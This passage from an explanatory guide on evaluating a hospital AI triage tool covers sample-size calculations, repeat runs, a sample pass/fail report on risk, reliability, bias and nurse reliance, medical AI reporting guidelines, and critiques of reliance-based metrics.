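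In step 4, two clinicians should label each record without seeing the tool's answer. Step 5 needs old records or simulated patients, because nobody should give nurses deliberately wrong advice about patients waiting for care. It also needs many cases where the nurse is right and the tool is wrong, and the earlier example had only 40 per 1,000 patients. Estimating to within 10 percentage points how often nurses keep their correct decisions could take 96 such cases, or about 2,400 ordinary patients. Adding mistakes to the tool's advice shortens the study, but too many would make nurses more suspicious of the tool than they would be at work.

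To find urgent patients whom the tool missed and who went home, the hospital has to follow up a random sample of the patients the tool didn't flag. Even then, the figures will vary a lot from month to month. A department that sees 1,500 patients a month gets about 60 urgent ones from group B, so the monthly estimate of the tool's sensitivity for that group has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

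Failures also tend to cluster, for example after a bad update. In Pan and colleagues' self-driving data, Waymo's monthly failure counts had about twice the variance expected if failures were independent. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the monthly trend from about 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of 2% a month could easily have been chance.

### How many cases?

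The hospital tool's 25-point gap in sensitivity comes from 60 urgent patients in group A and 40 in group B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of a difference, which here becomes:

margin = 1.96 × √[s_A(1 − s_A) ÷ n_A + s_B(1 − s_B) ÷ n_B]

The 95% margin of error for the difference in sensitivity between two groups is 1.96 × √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂), where s is a group's sensitivity and n is its number of urgent patients. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0015 + 0.0057) = 0.166, or about 17 percentage points. The 900 non-urgent patients don't reduce it, because sensitivity is calculated only from urgent patients. Halving the margin would take four times as many urgent patients in each group.

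Severe failures need a different calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A handy shortcut is 3 ÷ p. If one failure does turn up, the hospital needs about 4,700 cases in all.

| Claim about a triage tool | Patients needed |
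|---|---|
| Sensitivity gap known to within 17 points | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity gap known to within 10 points | 2,800 |
| Sensitivity gap known to within 5 points | 11,000 |
| Severe failures below 1 in 1,000, with none seen | 3,000 |
| Severe failures below 1 in 1,000, with one seen | 4,700 |

Showing that a gap is below a set limit takes more data than measuring the gap. Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the even tool, which finds 80% of urgent patients in both groups, has a gap of less than 10 points. With 2,800 patients, the margin of error is almost 10 points, so the tool would pass only if the observed gap were nearly zero. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs about 7,000 patients.

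A hospital with good archives could avoid most of that work. Sensitivity depends only on urgent cases, so evaluators could pull 336 urgent records from each group and get the same precision from 672 records in total. They would need a separate sample of non-urgent patients to measure false alarms. They would also have to find the urgent cases without relying on recorded diagnoses, because staff may have missed diagnoses more often in group B.

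For tools that give scores, *powerROC* (2025) describes a web calculator for the number of cases needed to estimate AUC. The user enters the expected AUC, the share of true cases and the width of the confidence interval (recommended maximum 0.1). To compare two tools, the hospital should test both on the same patients and analyse the differences patient by patient. In Miller's example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third without adding test cases.

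At 1,500 patients a month, a tool that only just met a standard of 1 severe failure in 1,000 patients would still fail severely about 18 times a year.

### How many repeat runs?

A small number of runs overstates outcome consistency by a predictable amount. If the true value is C, the expected score over K runs is:

expected score = C + (1 − C) ÷ K

The random tool's true value is 0.612, but on average it would score 0.81 with two runs, 0.69 with five and 0.63 with 20. Evaluators can correct for this by calculating (K × score − 1) ÷ (K − 1), where K is the number of runs, which gives the true value on average. Two runs are therefore enough to estimate the average over many patients, but finding out which patients get unstable answers takes many more.

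Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show the same effect with a measure called the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks instead of differences between runs. They ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, the general assistant benchmark. For GPT-4o, now an old model, on the easiest questions:

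| Runs per question | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0.648 | 0.614 | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.561 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that the estimate settles after 8 to 16 runs on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest. But much of the drift seems avoidable. With few runs, noise in each question's average is counted as a real difference between questions. Their variance figures imply a value of about 0.64 for two runs, so subtracting the noise should remove most of the error without more runs.

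Extra runs help less in measuring accuracy. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, going from one run to two cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, and going to six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a budget of 400 answers, running 100 cases four times each would give a standard error 68% lower than running ten cases 40 times each. Majority voting also has diminishing returns, with gains becoming small after about 20 runs in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.

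A common mistake is to count every run as a new case. Running 300 records ten times doesn't give 3,000 cases, and it can't rule out a severe failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula with this error. For GPT-5 on 50 questions with 64 runs each, it would give a margin of about 1.5 points, but the interval they report has a margin of 8.5 points, which is consistent with the correct method. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that does these calculations from a table of individual results.

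Miller also advises against turning down a model's randomness setting just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested. A hospital should test the model with the same settings its nurses will get.

### A one-page report

*Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy*, by Natali, Campagner and Cabitza, presents a free online tool that assesses medical AI on six separate dimensions: robustness, similarity between the training and test data, calibration, utility, agreement among the people who set the correct answers, and effect on human decisions. The tool is a good model for reporting several measures separately, but none of its six dimensions covers differences in errors between groups or users' trust.

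A report on the original hospital tool could look like the one below. The error counts and the nurses' decisions come from the earlier examples, but the other results and the standards are invented. The heading of a real report should also give the tool's version and settings, the dates and the number of runs.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Required | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: harm per patient, compared with reviewing everyone urgently | +0.19 | −0.25 to +0.63 | Below 0 | Unclear |
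| Risk: life-threatening conditions missed | 0 in 1,000 | Up to 3 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Unclear |
| Reliability: answers that changed on a second run | 0% | Up to 0.3% | Below 2% | Yes |
| Reliability: answers that changed when the notes were reworded | 3% | 2% to 4% | Below 5% | Yes |
| Bias: gap in sensitivity (A − B) | 25 points | 8 to 42 points | Within 10 points | Unclear |
| Bias: sensitivity in the worse-served group | 65% | 50% to 78% | Above 70% | Unclear |
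| Reliance: correct advice that nurses accepted after a wrong first decision | 90% | 80% to 95% | Above 75% | Yes |
| Reliance: correct decisions that nurses kept against wrong advice | 20% | 10% to 35% | Above 50% | No |
| Trust: average rating by 40 nurses (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.7 to 6.3 | None | – |

The hospital adopts the tool only if every requirement gets a "Yes". "Yes" means that the whole interval meets the standard, and "No" means that none of it does. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI agents, which would have to reach minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving from a pilot into ordinary use. They also warn that developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, which is a good reason for the hospital to keep its test records private.

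This tool doesn't qualify. Its one definite failure is in how nurses use it, and the hospital was counting on the nurses to catch its mistakes. Training might help if the mistakes are recognisable, but otherwise the hospital needs another safeguard.

Four results are "Unclear" because 1,000 patients are too few to settle them. If one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, the tool looks worse than reviewing everyone, but the difference depends on only 20 missed patients, and distinguishing a difference of that size from chance would take about 5,400 patients. Even the observed 25-point gap in sensitivity isn't quite enough to prove that the true gap exceeds 10 points. The tool still can't be used, because the rule requires proof that it is acceptable, rather than proof that it harms patients in group B.

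Bias has two lines because a developer could close the gap by making the tool worse for group A. Trust has no minimum because a rating of 6 could be justified or dangerous, depending on the other lines. The intervals for reliance are probably too narrow, because each nurse made many decisions and these tend to be similar. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error a third of its correct size on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

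### What the reporting guidelines cover

Medical researchers have checklists for reporting studies of AI tools. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies that develop or test a prediction model. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, covers the first small-scale use of a decision tool with real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

| | TRIPOD+AI | DECIDE-AI |
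|---|---|---|
| Risk | Performance measures, which can include clinical utility, but no item on observed harm | Errors, risks to patient safety and observed harm |
| Reliability | Performance measures, which can include calibration, and any variation between hospitals, but no item on repeat runs | Malfunctions and changes to the tool, but no item on repeat runs |
| Bias | Results for key subgroups, with confidence intervals, and any methods used to make the model fairer | Results for subgroups chosen in advance, and any methods used to make the tool fairer |
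| Trust | No item | No item, but users' agreement with the tool and changes of mind |

Trust is the only one of the four measures that both checklists leave out. The experts behind DECIDE-AI discussed it but found no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. Both checklists also omit the consistency part of reliability, so a study could satisfy them without running any case twice. This omission matters more for a language model, which may give different answers to the same input, than for an older prediction model that always gives the same answer.

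TRIPOD+AI requires researchers to justify their sample size, and DECIDE-AI's items on users' agreement cover much of what is needed to measure reliance. But both are lists of what to report, and Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers who didn't study how users learn to work with the tool need only say so.

Researchers often leave out the items most relevant to testing all four measures. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 early clinical studies against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. On average, the studies covered 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of those specific to AI, which include safety, errors and human factors. None of the studies cited the guideline, partly because nine came out before it did.

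Later guidelines in the sequence cover full trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, CONSORT-AI includes how people interact with the tool, what skills they need and an analysis of its errors. The same review argues that researchers should record from the start how clinicians review, override or act on advice, rather than first establishing that the predictions are accurate. The reliance results in the example report support this, because a hospital that tested only the tool would have missed the one definite failure.

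### Do these measures miss the tool's real value?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers depend too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance, which they shorten to "TRAP". In a typical study, a clinician reads a case, sees the AI's answer and accepts or rejects it. Sivaraman and colleagues see four problems with this:

- Clinicians may follow only part of the advice, or take an idea from it.
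- The tool may have a different role at work. Advice that appears after a doctor has already placed the order is useless, however good it is.
- The tool's task may be only part of the clinician's goal. A wrong diagnosis could still prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient.
- Clinicians may find other uses for the tool, such as using its explanations to talk to patients or to justify a decision to colleagues.

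The Kenyan trial supports the first point, because clinicians followed the advice partly much more often than fully. A study that counted only full acceptance would have missed most of the tool's influence. The second point is a good reason to write down the tool's role in step 1. Testing the hospital tool as a second opinion would give only weak evidence of how it would perform as an alarm.

The third point is less convincing as a defence of wrong advice, which can also lead to needless tests or false reassurance. Only data on patient outcomes can show which effect is larger. *Over-Relying on Reliance* is also a position paper that draws on earlier studies, including several by its authors, but doesn't measure how much value the usual metrics miss.

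The criticism applies less to a triage tool than to a model that drafts a treatment plan, because the triage tool estimates whether a patient is urgent, which is nearly what the nurse has to decide. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance, but they also want studies that resemble real work and measure what clinicians are trying to achieve. To do this, the hospital could record what each nurse did, such as calling a doctor or moving the patient, and how long urgent patients waited for treatment. It could also ask the nurses what else they use the tool for.

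The report should list any benefits separately, but they shouldn't make up for a failed minimum. If the tool were excellent for handovers between shifts but poor at finding urgent patients in group B, the hospital could keep it for handovers.

### What to do first when money is short

The main expense is usually people's time. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes per record on 672 records, labelling alone takes a combined 224 hours. Computing can be expensive too. Because of the cost, Mustahsan and colleagues used only 50 of one benchmark's 824 questions and ran their most expensive agent eight times per question instead of 64.

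A hospital with little money could work in this order, and stop as soon as the tool clearly fails:

1. Agree on the decision, the harms and the minimum standards, which takes only a few meetings.
2. Run existing records twice, and once more with reworded notes. Nobody has to know the correct answers to see whether the tool's answers change.
3. Label urgent and non-urgent records from each group. The same labels supply the error counts for both risk and bias, so this is the best use of the first large sum.
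4. Give a small group of nurses some cases with wrong advice.
5. Follow patients' outcomes during a supervised pilot, which is slow and expensive but provides the only direct evidence of harm.

The order of the steps depends on how the hospital will use the tool. If its output takes effect without anyone checking it, the fourth step is unnecessary and the hospital should spend the money on more tests under changed conditions. If nurses are the main safeguard, the study of nurses should come before any large labelling project, because even a fairly accurate tool could be unsafe with users who never question it.

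A trust questionnaire takes almost no effort, so the nurses can fill one in during the fourth step. If the hospital can measure only one thing about the nurses, though, it should record their decisions.
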